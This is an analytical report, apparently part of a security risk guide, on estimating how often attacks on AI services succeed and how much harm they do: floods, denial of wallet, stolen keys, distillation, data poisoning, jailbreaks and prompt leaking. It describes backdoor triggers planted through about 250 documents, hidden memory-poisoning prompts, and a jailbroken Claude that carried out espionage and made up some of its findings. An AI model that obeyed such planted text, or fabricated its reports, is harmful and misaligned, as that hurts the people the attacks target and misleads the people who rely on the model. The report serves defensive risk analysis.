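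Poisoning attacks have no obvious unit for counting. Check Point Research cites a pro-Russian network that published an estimated 3.6 million articles on about 150 sites in 2024, and an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's narratives about a third of the time. An analyst could count that as one campaign, ten affected services or 3.6 million poisoned documents. In Microsoft's 50 cases, ordinary businesses hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" links so that an assistant would remember the businesses as trustworthy sources. The figure counts the attempts Microsoft found, not how many people clicked the links or how many services changed their answers.

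### Why equal numbers of successes leave unequal records

Suppose that in one year 100 floods take services offline and 100 attackers obtain a hidden system prompt. Customers notice an outage at once and complain in public, so 90 of the outages are recorded in a database. A leak doesn't interrupt the service, and the attacker may tell nobody, so only 5 of the leaks are recorded. A ranking based on those records would make floods look 18 times as frequent as leaks, although the two are equally common.

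The recorded number of leaks can fall that low even if no single step loses very much. Mengesha and colleagues describe filters between an event and a database entry, namely detection, attribution, disclosure and capture, and the losses compound. If operators notice half of the 100 leaks, recognize half of those as attacks, and disclose 40% of those, and the database picks up half of the disclosures, the count goes from 100 to 50, 25, 10 and finally 5. If operators start noticing every leak, the recorded count for the year doubles to 10 even though attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

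Dividing the number of recorded incidents by the share that gets recorded gives an estimate of the true number. If 90% of outages and 5% of leaks get recorded, and the records show 90 outages and 5 leaks, then there were about 100 of each. But nobody knows these shares exactly, and an error of a given size changes the estimate most when the share is smallest.

| Recorded successes | Share assumed to reach the record | Estimated successes |
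|---|---:|---:|
| 90 outages | 85% | 106 |
| 90 outages | 95% | 95 |
| 5 leaks | 2% | 250 |
| 5 leaks | 10% | 50 |

The estimate for outages barely changes, but leaks could be half as common as outages or more than twice as common. Which attack ranks as more frequent depends on a guess about how many leaks stay hidden.

The lowest and highest possible share of each attack can be calculated without guessing what went unreported. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds of this kind, which the economist Charles Manski developed and which widen as the unreported share grows. A simplified version works for the 95 recorded events above, 5 of which were leaks. If another 95 events went unrecorded, anywhere from none to all of them could have been leaks, so leaks made up between 5 and 100 of the 190 events, or between 3% and 53%. This range is too wide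 to rank the attacks, but the records alone don't support a narrower one.

New reporting laws will not soon narrow the uncertainty in these estimates. The EU's AI Act requires some providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the authorities do not have to combine or publish those reports.

Poisoning is the hardest of the five attacks to count because its effects can take so long to appear. An attacker alters a web page, a developer collects it months later, and the model trained on it reaches customers later still. A model with a planted backdoor passes ordinary tests because the testers do not know the trigger phrase, and planted false information leads to wrong answers that look like the mistakes models make anyway. An operator who suspects poisoning still has to find the source. The altered page may be gone by then, and Check Point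 Research cites a finding from late 2025 that about 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model of any size.

Conspicuous attacks can also last a long time. Check Point Research reports that people downloaded a model falsely labeled as an OpenAI privacy filter 244,000 times before researchers found that it installed malicious software. The company classes this as a supply-chain attack, not poisoning. A backdoor that changes only a few answers would leave researchers much less evidence to find.

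Late discovery also creates false trends. Suppose 12 poisonings succeed every year, and investigators discover a quarter of them in the same year, another quarter the next year, and the rest never. At the end of 2026, the recorded totals are 6 for 2024, 6 for 2025 and 3 for 2026, so poisoning appears to have halved. Recording the date of each attack separately from the date of its discovery lets an analyst treat the latest year as incomplete, but the half that investigators never discover will still be missing from the totals.

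For poisoning, it is often better to enter a range or leave the entry blank. Mengesha and colleagues advise giving no estimate when the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest. If experts think a service might suffer a successful poisoning anywhere from once every 5 years to once every 1,000 years, the highest rate is 200 times the lowest. An operator who still needs a ranking can compute it at both ends of the range and see whether poisoning's rank changes.

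## Estimating harm from traffic floods, bots and data poisoning

To turn an attack's frequency into a yearly loss, an analyst needs to know how much harm one successful attack does. This depends on who the victim is, what they lose, how long the loss lasts and what the repair costs, and the analyst needs to check these answers against documented cases. Identifying the victim needs particular care, because an attack that costs an operator nothing can bankrupt one of its customers.

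### Floods that fill the network

A network flood costs the operator and its users time, and companies that have built products on top of the service may find that those products stop working too. The flood leaves the model and the data intact, so once the traffic stops, or the operator's filters catch it, there is nothing to rebuild. The operator's own loss is roughly

loss = hours down × income per hour × share of that income that never comes back + cost of responding.

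Suppose a service earns $3,000 an hour and a flood takes it offline for two hours. Most customers come back later in the day, but 40% of the sales are lost permanently, and overtime and refunds come to $1,600. The operator loses 2 × $3,000 × 0.4 + $1,600 = $4,000. A subscription service might lose no sales at all, since its users have already paid for the month. Those users would still lose two hours of use, which an estimate based only on the operator's accounts would leave out.

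The disruption of ChatGPT in November 2023 shows how hard it can be to measure the length of an outage. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is down again*, the chat service and its API partly failed for about two and a half hours on November 7. The next morning OpenAI reported a major outage, which it was investigating at 5:54 Pacific time and had fixed by 7:46. Intermittent outages followed from about midday. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals ChatGPT Is Being DDoS-ed* quotes OpenAI's status message from 7:49 that evening, which attributed them to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". OpenAI later reported that it had resolved the problem (Search Engine Journal, 2023). The hacktivist group Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility, but OpenAI named no attacker at the time.

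These periods add up to more than 12 hours. However, OpenAI's message about a DDoS attack referred to the periodic outages, which by then had been going on for nearly eight hours, and the service worked for part of that time. If a quarter of requests failed during those eight hours, the loss was about the same as from two hours of complete outage.

The cause of the outages was also uncertain at first. The Stack reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested earlier that week that unexpectedly high interest in new services was causing them. It adds that the company's engineers mistook the rush of real users at ChatGPT's launch for a DDoS attack. Attributing every hour of disruption in a busy week to an attacker will probably overstate the harm.

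In January 2025, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek temporarily limited new registrations after its performance degraded starting on a Monday morning, according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. Existing users could still log in. DeepSeek did not say what kind of attack it was. TechRadar's *DeepSeek forced to pause new signups following large scale cyberattack* called a DDoS attack possible, based on which systems were affected. Because the type of attack is unconfirmed, this case is weaker evidence about floods than the ChatGPT one.

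The restriction on registration was expensive because it came just after DeepSeek's app became the most popular free app in the US. Suppose 200,000 people tried to register during the restriction, a fifth of them never came back, and each would have been worth $2 to the company. DeepSeek would have lost $80,000 without any outage for existing users, so a measure of harm that counts only hours offline would miss the loss.

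### Requests that cost more to answer than to send

Some requests cause harm after they reach the model. Language model providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that may be a whole word or a few letters. Suppose an operator offers a free chat assistant and pays a provider $3 for every million tokens the model reads and $15 for every million it writes. The figures below are assumptions that an operator would replace with its own.

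| | Ordinary question | Demanding request |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tokens read | 500 | 20,000 |
| Tokens written | 300 | 2,000 |
| Cost of reading | $0.0015 | $0.06 |
| Cost of writing | $0.0045 | $0.03 |
| Total cost | $0.006 | $0.09 |

A program that sends 10,000 demanding requests an hour, fewer than three a second, costs the operator $900 an hour, or $43,200 over a 48-hour weekend. The same number of ordinary questions would cost $60 an hour. If the attacker rents a machine for $1 an hour, every dollar the attacker spends costs the operator $900.

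This attack is called denial of wallet. It harms the operator by running up a bill, which the operator may not notice until the invoice arrives. Attackers can cause charges greater than their own spending only if they don't pay for each answer. Someone paying the same prices through a personal account would have to spend $900 to run up $900 of charges. The services most at risk are therefore free ones, those with a flat monthly fee, and those where an attacker has obtained another customer's key.

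A spending cap limits the bill but can cause an outage. If the operator in this example sets a hard limit of $5,000 a month, the attacker uses it up in about five and a half hours, and the assistant then stops answering everyone until the operator raises the limit. A small charity might prefer the outage to the bill, but a hospital that relies on the assistant might not. Limiting requests per account partly avoids this dilemma. At 100 requests an hour per account, the attacker needs 100 accounts to keep up the same flood, which is one reason mass account creation matters.

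An operator that runs the model on its own hardware doesn't pay per token, so the same requests do harm by slowing the service. The average number of requests in progress equals the number arriving per second multiplied by the seconds each one takes. If a demanding request takes 20 seconds, 10,000 an hour means an average of about 56 in progress. Hardware that can handle only 50 at once builds up a backlog, and customers wait longer and longer.

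The security company CrowdStrike distinguishes "LLMjacking", where attackers take over a company's access to a model for their own use, from "Cost Harvesting", where they deliberately run up the company's charges (Business Standard, 2026). This difference in purpose helps investigators, but the victim may receive the same bill either way.

### Stolen credentials

Criminals can resell a stolen API key, and many buyers just want cheap access to an expensive model. Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a gray market of "transfer stations", services that resell access at a fraction of the normal price. In cases the team handled, attackers connected exposed credentials to one of these services within minutes, and the charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone discovered and contained the theft.

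Unit 42's cases are probably worse than average, since a company with a $300 loss is unlikely to hire an incident-response team, but they show how high the loss from one key can go. Many providers set no limit on the tokens an account can use, and because they bill in cycles, the victim may notice nothing for weeks. Unit 42 also says that victims are very unlikely to get the money back.

The cost of a theft depends largely on how long it lasts. The consultancy KPMG estimates that fraudulent use of a stolen key can cost up to thousands of dollars an hour. At $5,000 an hour, a thief would run up a million dollars in 200 hours, or a little over eight days. If an alert goes off when spending reaches $10,000 and someone cancels the key at once, the theft ends after two hours and costs a hundredth as much. An alert is less useful when the thief has a developer's whole account. Unit 42 warns that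 the thief can then remove the billing limit and turn off the alerts.

Canceling the key stops the charges, but the harm may continue. The security company Sysdig points out that a model may be connected to a company's files and databases, so an intruder who gains access to the model can sometimes reach those too. KPMG also describes attackers who compromised LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different model providers, so that it stored every key that went through it. LiteLLM has more than 95 million downloads a month, but the number of stolen keys could be far smaller.

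If a customer pays the charges run up with a stolen key, the model provider receives money for every token and may record no loss. A provider that ranks attacks by its own losses would then put stolen keys near the bottom, while a small company that buys access might reasonably put them first.

### Fake accounts and copied models

An idle fake account does a service operator little harm beyond any free credit it receives and the work of removing it. If the operator gives each new account $5 of credit, 24,000 fake accounts can use at most $120,000. The greater harm comes from how the accounts are used, and since the start of 2026 developers have published a good deal about their use to copy models.

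In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes an attack when a rival collects the answers secretly and against the owner's terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of doing this to its Claude models, and Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described much larger campaigns.

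| Developer accused by Anthropic | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | – |
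| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

These are one company's accusations against its competitors. Anthropic also campaigns for export controls on advanced chips, and argues in the February disclosure that the attacks strengthen the case for them. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September allegations, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected similar accusations from the US government, saying they lacked factual and legal grounds. Anthropic can count the requests on its own systems fairly well, but outsiders cannot easily check who sent them.

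Other developers have reported the same kind of attack. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google counted over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model in a single campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. OpenAI says the operators did not compromise a database or get direct access to stored user conversations.

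#### Pricing a copy

When a rival copies a developer's model, the developer still has the model but loses some computation and perhaps some future sales. The lost computation is easier to estimate. If each of the 151 million exchanges cost Anthropic two cents to produce and nobody paid for them, that campaign used about $3 million of computing.

Lost sales are much harder to estimate, and the rival's savings are not a reliable substitute. Anthropic says that copying lets a rival acquire capabilities at a fraction of the normal cost, but a rival that saves $50 million has not necessarily taken $50 million in sales from Anthropic. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, so a copy sold only there takes few customers from Claude, but the same copy sold cheaply in Europe could take many.

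The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to the loss. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The first million answers may therefore be worth much more to a rival than the last hundred million, so a campaign ten times as large may do much less than ten times the harm.

Some of the harm falls on people who have never used Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations to it. The material included names, email addresses, company data and working passwords. Anthropic also argues that a copied model does not inherit the original's safeguards, so people could use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That could be by far the largest harm on the list, but it depends on what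 the copy can do and who uses it, which can't be determined by counting accounts.

#### What blocking the accounts achieves

Banning an account stops its future requests but does not recover the answers it has already collected. Networks also replace banned accounts. Anthropic says that Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts after a ban. It also found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* that stopping the problem completely is very hard but that slowing it down is worthwhile.

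Stronger defenses seem to help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut data collection by around 90 to 99%. But some of that harm may have moved to other models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on the best-protected Claude model and switched to an older Claude model and to a model from another American developer. An industry-wide estimate should subtract only the copying that stopped altogether.

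Anthropic says it turned away significant revenue when it blocked the unwanted traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports a false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day could wrongly block up to 100,000 of them.

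### Poisoned data

The people who rely on a poisoned service's answers usually bear the first loss. The operator pays later, when it has to find the cause and repair the model. A rough estimate is

loss = affected answers per day × loss per affected answer × days until repair + cost of repair.

The poisoning in the earlier example could cost $600,000 in this way. A service gives 100,000 answers a day, and the poisoned data spoils one in 10,000, or 10 a day. Each bad answer costs a user $20 on average, so users lose $200 a day. After 500 days they have lost $100,000, and the operator then spends $500,000 to trace the data and retrain the model.

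The repair would be far cheaper if the attacker had altered a document that the service looks up while answering, because the operator could delete that document and rebuild the search index. If the operator took two weeks to notice the attack and spent $2,000 on the repair, with the same 10 bad answers a day, the total would be $4,800. An analyst should therefore estimate the two cases separately, even if the ranking later combines them.

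#### The 250-document experiment

In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison because they train on so much text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

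The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, making eight combinations. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and trained every version three times, for 72 models in all. The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

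The researchers gave the models 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the outputs. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and gibberish scores very high. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 in every size of model by the end of training.

For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the full collection held about 155 million documents, and only about one in 620,000 was poisoned. A random sample would have to be very large to be likely to include one.

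The experiment is weaker evidence about harm. A model that writes gibberish after a phrase only the attacker knows is a nuisance to the very few people who will type that phrase. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during training, whereas many other backdoors need further training before their effects show. The experiment therefore did not measure how many documents an attacker would need to make a finished commercial assistant recommend a fraudulent bank or write unsafe code. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the result does not support some summaries' suggestion that the finding covers models of "any size".

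Two further experiments come closer to testing real damage. In one, researchers trained a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage. The backdoor gradually weakened when training continued on clean text, and how quickly it weakened depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. The researchers had only three such comparisons and did not draw a general rule from them. Still, a backdoor planted early in training may do less harm than one planted at the end.

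In the other experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. This backdoor is harmful, and its success again depended largely on the number of poisoned examples. But the attacker in this test could alter the fine-tuning data, which is much harder for a stranger to reach than the public web. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of such access less well.

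An operator should be careful about using success rates from published research. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) compares studies by features such as the stage of training, the percentage of data poisoned and whether the attacker trained the model. A success rate from a study in which the attacker controlled the whole training process is weak evidence of what someone who can only edit a web page could achieve.

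The real cases mentioned earlier are milder than a hidden backdoor. In Microsoft's 50 examples, businesses wanted an assistant to favor them, and a user can presumably undo the effect by deleting the stored memory. The pro-Russian network that published millions of articles may have done more harm, since chatbots repeated its claims to people who did not know the source. Estimating that harm would require knowing how many people saw, believed and acted on the claims.

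### Setting a lasting harm beside a two-hour outage

The attacks differ most in when the loss ends and how much of it a repair can reverse.

| Successful attack | The loss continues until | What remains after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Network flood | The traffic stops or filters catch it | Missed sales and deadlines |
| Demanding requests | The operator blocks the sender or hits a spending cap | The bill |
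| Stolen API key | The owner cancels the key | The bill, and any data the thief copied |
| Copied model | There is no clear end | The rival's copy |
| Poisoned document in a search store | The operator deletes it | Decisions that users based on wrong answers |
| Poisoned training data | The operator retrains or replaces the model | The same, often over a longer period |

The result can depend on when the analyst adds up the losses. Thirty days after the two-hour outage, the operator knows it lost about $4,000. Users lose $6,000 over the same period after the poisoning, but the recorded loss is zero because nobody has noticed the attack. The estimate has to include a guess about losses over the remaining 470 days and the cost of the eventual repair. If each bad answer costs users $1,000 instead of $20, for example by misdirecting a payment, they lose $300,000 in the first 30 days and $5 million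 over the full 500. A wrong guess about how long the poisoning stays hidden can then change the estimate by millions of dollars.

An outage does a little harm to every user, while poisoning may do a lot of harm to a few people who never learn the cause. Suppose the outage keeps 50,000 users waiting for two hours each, a total of 100,000 hours. If an hour of waiting costs a user 50 cents, the users lose $50,000, which is less than the $100,000 that bad answers, at $20 each, cost over 500 days. At $2 an hour they lose $200,000, and the outage is worse for users. Neither price is obviously wrong. A student who wants help with an essay may lose nothing by waiting, but a company whose product depends on the service may lose a great deal.

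Attacks with the same total cost can still burden an operator unequally. One hundred and fifty outages at $4,000 each cost $600,000, the same as the single poisoning. Spread over ten years, the outages cost $60,000 a year, which an operator with $200,000 in reserve can probably absorb. The poisoning requires $500,000 in repairs in one year, and the same operator might go out of business before it finished retraining the model.

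## Estimating harm from jailbreaking and prompt leaking

The harm from a successful jailbreak or prompt leak depends on what the output contains and what somebody does with it. The attack usually costs the operator nothing at the time, since the service keeps running and the attacker is often an ordinary user. The formula for a network flood, which starts from hours of lost income, would therefore give a harm of zero.

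Jailbreaks are also harder to repair. An operator can stop a flood by filtering it out or a stolen key by cancelling it, but blocking one jailbreak leaves the model open to the next, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's policy that model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, supports this. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of forbidden request, in every system they tried to break.

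One jailbreak method can produce many successes, so the analyst has to count methods and successes separately. If a developer spends $20,000 blocking a method that 2,000 people have used, the repair adds $10 to the harm of each success, compared with $20,000 if only one person had used it.

### What a jailbreak can lead to

The outcomes of a jailbreak form a rough scale, with the least harmful at the top.

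| Outcome | Who usually loses | What the analyst has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing text | The operator | How many people see it, and who they are |
| Information available elsewhere | Often nobody | How much effort the answer saved the user |
| Real help with a crime | The victims of the crime | How much worse the model made the crime |
| Unauthorized action by a model with tools | Whoever owns the money, data or systems affected | What the tools can reach, and whether anyone can undo the action |

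Individual cases can depart from this order. A $20 refund that a customer tricks a shop's AI assistant into issuing is an unauthorized action, but it is far less harmful than helping an extortionist.

Embarrassing text does harm only when other people see it. A user who gets a chat assistant to write an obscene poem and then closes the window has hurt nobody, but if he posts it with the company's logo visible, the company may lose customers. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026), written for the bug bounty company Intigriti, gives the example of a model that produces hateful language, which would affect a company's reputation very differently in the marketing for a children's book than on an internal page. Barlow argues that companies should pay bounties according to the severity of the outcome, since a crude jailbreak that causes real damage matters more than an elegant one whose output the customer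 doesn't care about.

When the forbidden answer is already on a public web page, the jailbreak may have saved the user only a search. The harm to count is the difference that the model made:

harm due to the jailbreak = harm with the model's help − harm that would have happened anyway.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses "uplift" to mean the harm an attacker does with a model beyond what he would have done without it. Suppose a fraudster steals $10,000 a month with phishing emails he writes himself, and $13,000 a month with emails written by a jailbroken model. The jailbreak accounts for $3,000 a month, because he would have stolen the rest without it.

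An answer made of public facts may still give uplift. The UK AI Security Institute tested something close to this by asking non-experts to write laboratory plans for work with viruses. Those who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean a success rate of about 34% with the models. Much of the information was presumably public, but the models could select and arrange it for a beginner. A feasible plan is still far from a finished experiment, and the study measured the general help that models give, not the effect of a jailbreak.

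Some documented cases clearly involve real help with a crime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay). He probably could not have written it himself, so most of the harm counts as uplift. In a case from Anthropic's 2026 report, AI agents did nearly all the work when criminals broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customer organizations.

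However, not all misuse requires a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute found that models answered some malicious requests without one. For each case of misuse, the analyst should ask whether the model would have refused a plain request. If it would have complied, the analyst should still count the harm as misuse but not attribute it to jailbreaking.

A model with tools can do harm without a person acting on its answer. If the tools belong to the operator, their permissions limit the loss. For example, an assistant that can refund at most $50 per order cannot give away a customer's savings. The operator's permissions, however strict, do not limit an attacker who connects the model to his own tools.

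### Victims outside the service

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation in which the attackers used its coding tool, Claude Code, with their own hacking tools. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

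The operation did not interrupt Anthropic's service, and the company probably lost little more than the cost of a ten-day investigation and some new safeguards. The organizations the group broke into bore the rest of the harm. Suppose there were five of them, each lost $2 million, and the investigation cost $200,000. The attack then did $10.2 million of harm in total, but only $200,000 if the analyst counts just the operator's losses. An operator may have good reasons to rank attacks by its own losses, but a regulator who relied on that ranking would badly underestimate the harm from jailbreaking.

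The model's share of the $10 million is harder to estimate. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but the group might have hired people to do that work instead. If human hackers would have broken into three of the five organizations anyway, the model accounts for two intrusions, or $4 million. Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

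Anthropic sees only how its own models are used. It also concludes from the case that defenders need such models, and it has a commercial interest in saying so. But it has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure of its own safeguards, so the basic facts are probably right.

An attack can go through several organizations before it reaches the final victim. Anthropic describes an attacker who obtained a company's AI API key through the company's software suppliers, then used the key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. Any charges on the key count as harm from stolen credentials. The retail chain's loss counts as harm from jailbreaking only if the attacker had to get around the model's refusals.

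### The average jailbreak and the worst one

Many jailbreaks do very little harm. The user gets a rude joke or a fact he could have looked up, and even a dangerous answer is useless to someone who lacks the skill, equipment or will to act on it. If the typical successful jailbreak is the right measure of harm, jailbreaking should rank low unless it happens extremely often.

Some people add that jailbroken models give worse answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, tested this. It is hard to grade instructions for a bomb, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mainly in mathematics and biology. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway, and compared the accuracy with that of the same model before it learned to refuse:

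jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy.

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that is lost when it is jailbroken, so a fall from 90% to 45% is a tax of 50%. The researchers left out questions that the model still refused, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers it gave. Some jailbreaks cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, but the best ones barely reduced it.

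An attacker can choose a jailbreak with a low tax, so the experiment gives little support to the claim that jailbreaks are harmless. It also used models that are now old. In the UK AI Security Institute's later tests, jailbroken models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. The institute cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because a novice may be unable to use the answer. The case for low harm therefore depends on what people do with the answers, and nobody outside the developers has much data on that.

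The argument that the worst cases should dominate the harm estimate is mostly arithmetic. The operator in the earlier example has 100 successful jailbreaks a month, or 1,200 a year, and spends $50 cleaning up after each. Suppose a very small share of these jailbreaks also lead to disasters that each cost other people $6 million.

| Assumed rate of disasters | Average harm per success | Share of total harm due to disasters |
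|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 120,000 successes | $100 | 50% |
| 1 in 12,000 successes | $550 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,200 successes | $5,050 | 99% |

At the middle rate, a disaster happens about once every ten years. In the other nine years the operator records $50 per success and could easily conclude that jailbreaks do little harm. The operator also cannot tell from its records which rate is right. Even if one success in 400 led to a disaster, there would still be about a 5% chance of no disaster in a year with 1,200 successes.

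Published cases show that serious harm happens, but not how often. Anthropic says that the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them because they were notable and novel. Averaging their losses would therefore give a poor estimate of the harm from typical misuse.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a larger group, 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 by how much concern it deserved. The average score was 46.8, and the espionage group scored 100. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise.

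Counting attack techniques would not have revealed how dangerous that group was. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used and fewer than several low-risk accounts. The group stood out because it had set up the model to carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. Guru and colleagues did not measure losses in dollars. Their sample also leaves out everyone who jailbreaks a model for fun, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of all jailbreaks cause harm.

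The strongest objection to letting the worst cases dominate is that developers defend hardest against them. When the UK AI Security Institute tested two models released six months apart, its experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first for biological misuse and more than 7 hours for the second. Other harmful requests are often much easier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of a talk by a researcher at the institute, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Multiplying the worst possible harm by the success rate of all jailbreaks therefore overstates the risk. If 1% of all attempts succeed, but only 0.01% of attempts to get the most dangerous content do, the estimate is 100 times too high.

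This objection has limits, because seven hours is only about one working day for a determined expert, who can then reuse the method until the developer blocks it. Protection also varies between models, and the institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. It attributes most of the difference to the effort developers put into their defenses, so an operator cannot assume that a more capable model is safer.

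A company that develops the most capable models should give the most weight to the worst cases, because its models may provide help that an attacker cannot get elsewhere. A shop that runs an assistant on someone else's model adds much less to the danger, because an attacker who wants malicious software can usually go straight to the same model or to one that he can download and run himself. The downloadable model is 15 times easier to compromise, according to Davies. The shop should worry more about embarrassing text and about what its own tools can do. Both companies should report the typical loss and the worst plausible loss separately, because an average of $550 is far from both a typical loss of $50 and a worst case of $6 million.

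### What a leaked prompt gives away

Harm from prompt leaking is easier to estimate than harm from jailbreaking because the operator can read its own prompt and judge what publishing it would do. If the prompt only sets a friendly tone and tells the assistant to stick to cooking, a leak is harmless.

OWASP's advice for 2026 amounts to applying this test in advance. According to Invicti, OWASP now extends its warning about system prompts to all hidden context, and developers should assume attackers can discover it. OWASP rates the severity of a leak from informational to critical. According to SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a leak is informational when the text contains no secrets or security-relevant logic. It is critical when it leads to large-scale data theft or greater privileges in a connected system, because the text contains credentials or the application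 relies on its secrecy to control access.

Business rules can fall anywhere between these extremes. In one of SecureFlag's scenarios, a support chatbot's prompt contains the code that identifies premium customers. An attacker who reads the code can claim to be a premium customer and may get services he has not paid for. The leak is harmful because the software accepts the claim without checking it.

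Yang and colleagues measured how often prompts leak and what they contain. They chose 200 applications from each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Alibaba's Tongyi, and submitted every test question ten times. Where possible, they asked the developer to confirm that the output was the real prompt. Otherwise, they accepted the output only if at least seven of the ten answers had consistent content and two researchers agreed. This second check reduces the risk of accepting an invented prompt, but a model can repeat the same invention.

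Yang and colleagues judged that 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (89%) leaked their prompts, with rates on individual platforms ranging from 81% to 93.5%. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a similar result from Ogundoyin and colleagues, who found that 92.2% of 14,904 customized versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable. Telling the model to keep the prompt secret did not help much. About 52% of the leaking applications in Yang and colleagues' study had such an instruction.

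The contents were much less alarming than the leak rate.

| What the leaked prompt contained | Share of leaking applications | What someone could do with it |
|---|---:|---|
| Task instructions and operating rules | 100% | Copy the application |
| Workflow details, such as tools and their inputs | 5.1% | Plan a second attack |
| Private documents | 4.7% | Read or publish them |
| The developer's personal details | 2.9% | Harass or impersonate the developer |
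| Access secrets, such as API keys | 1.6% | Use a service at the developer's expense |
| Rules that protect the model | 0.8% | Look for ways around them |

Only about 17 of the 1,064 leaking applications exposed access secrets. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had put the key for a mapping service in the prompt. If each of these leaks costs $5,000 and the others cost nothing, the average is about $80 per leaking application. That average could be useful to a platform that hosts thousands of applications, but an individual operator does not need it because they can check their own prompt for a key.

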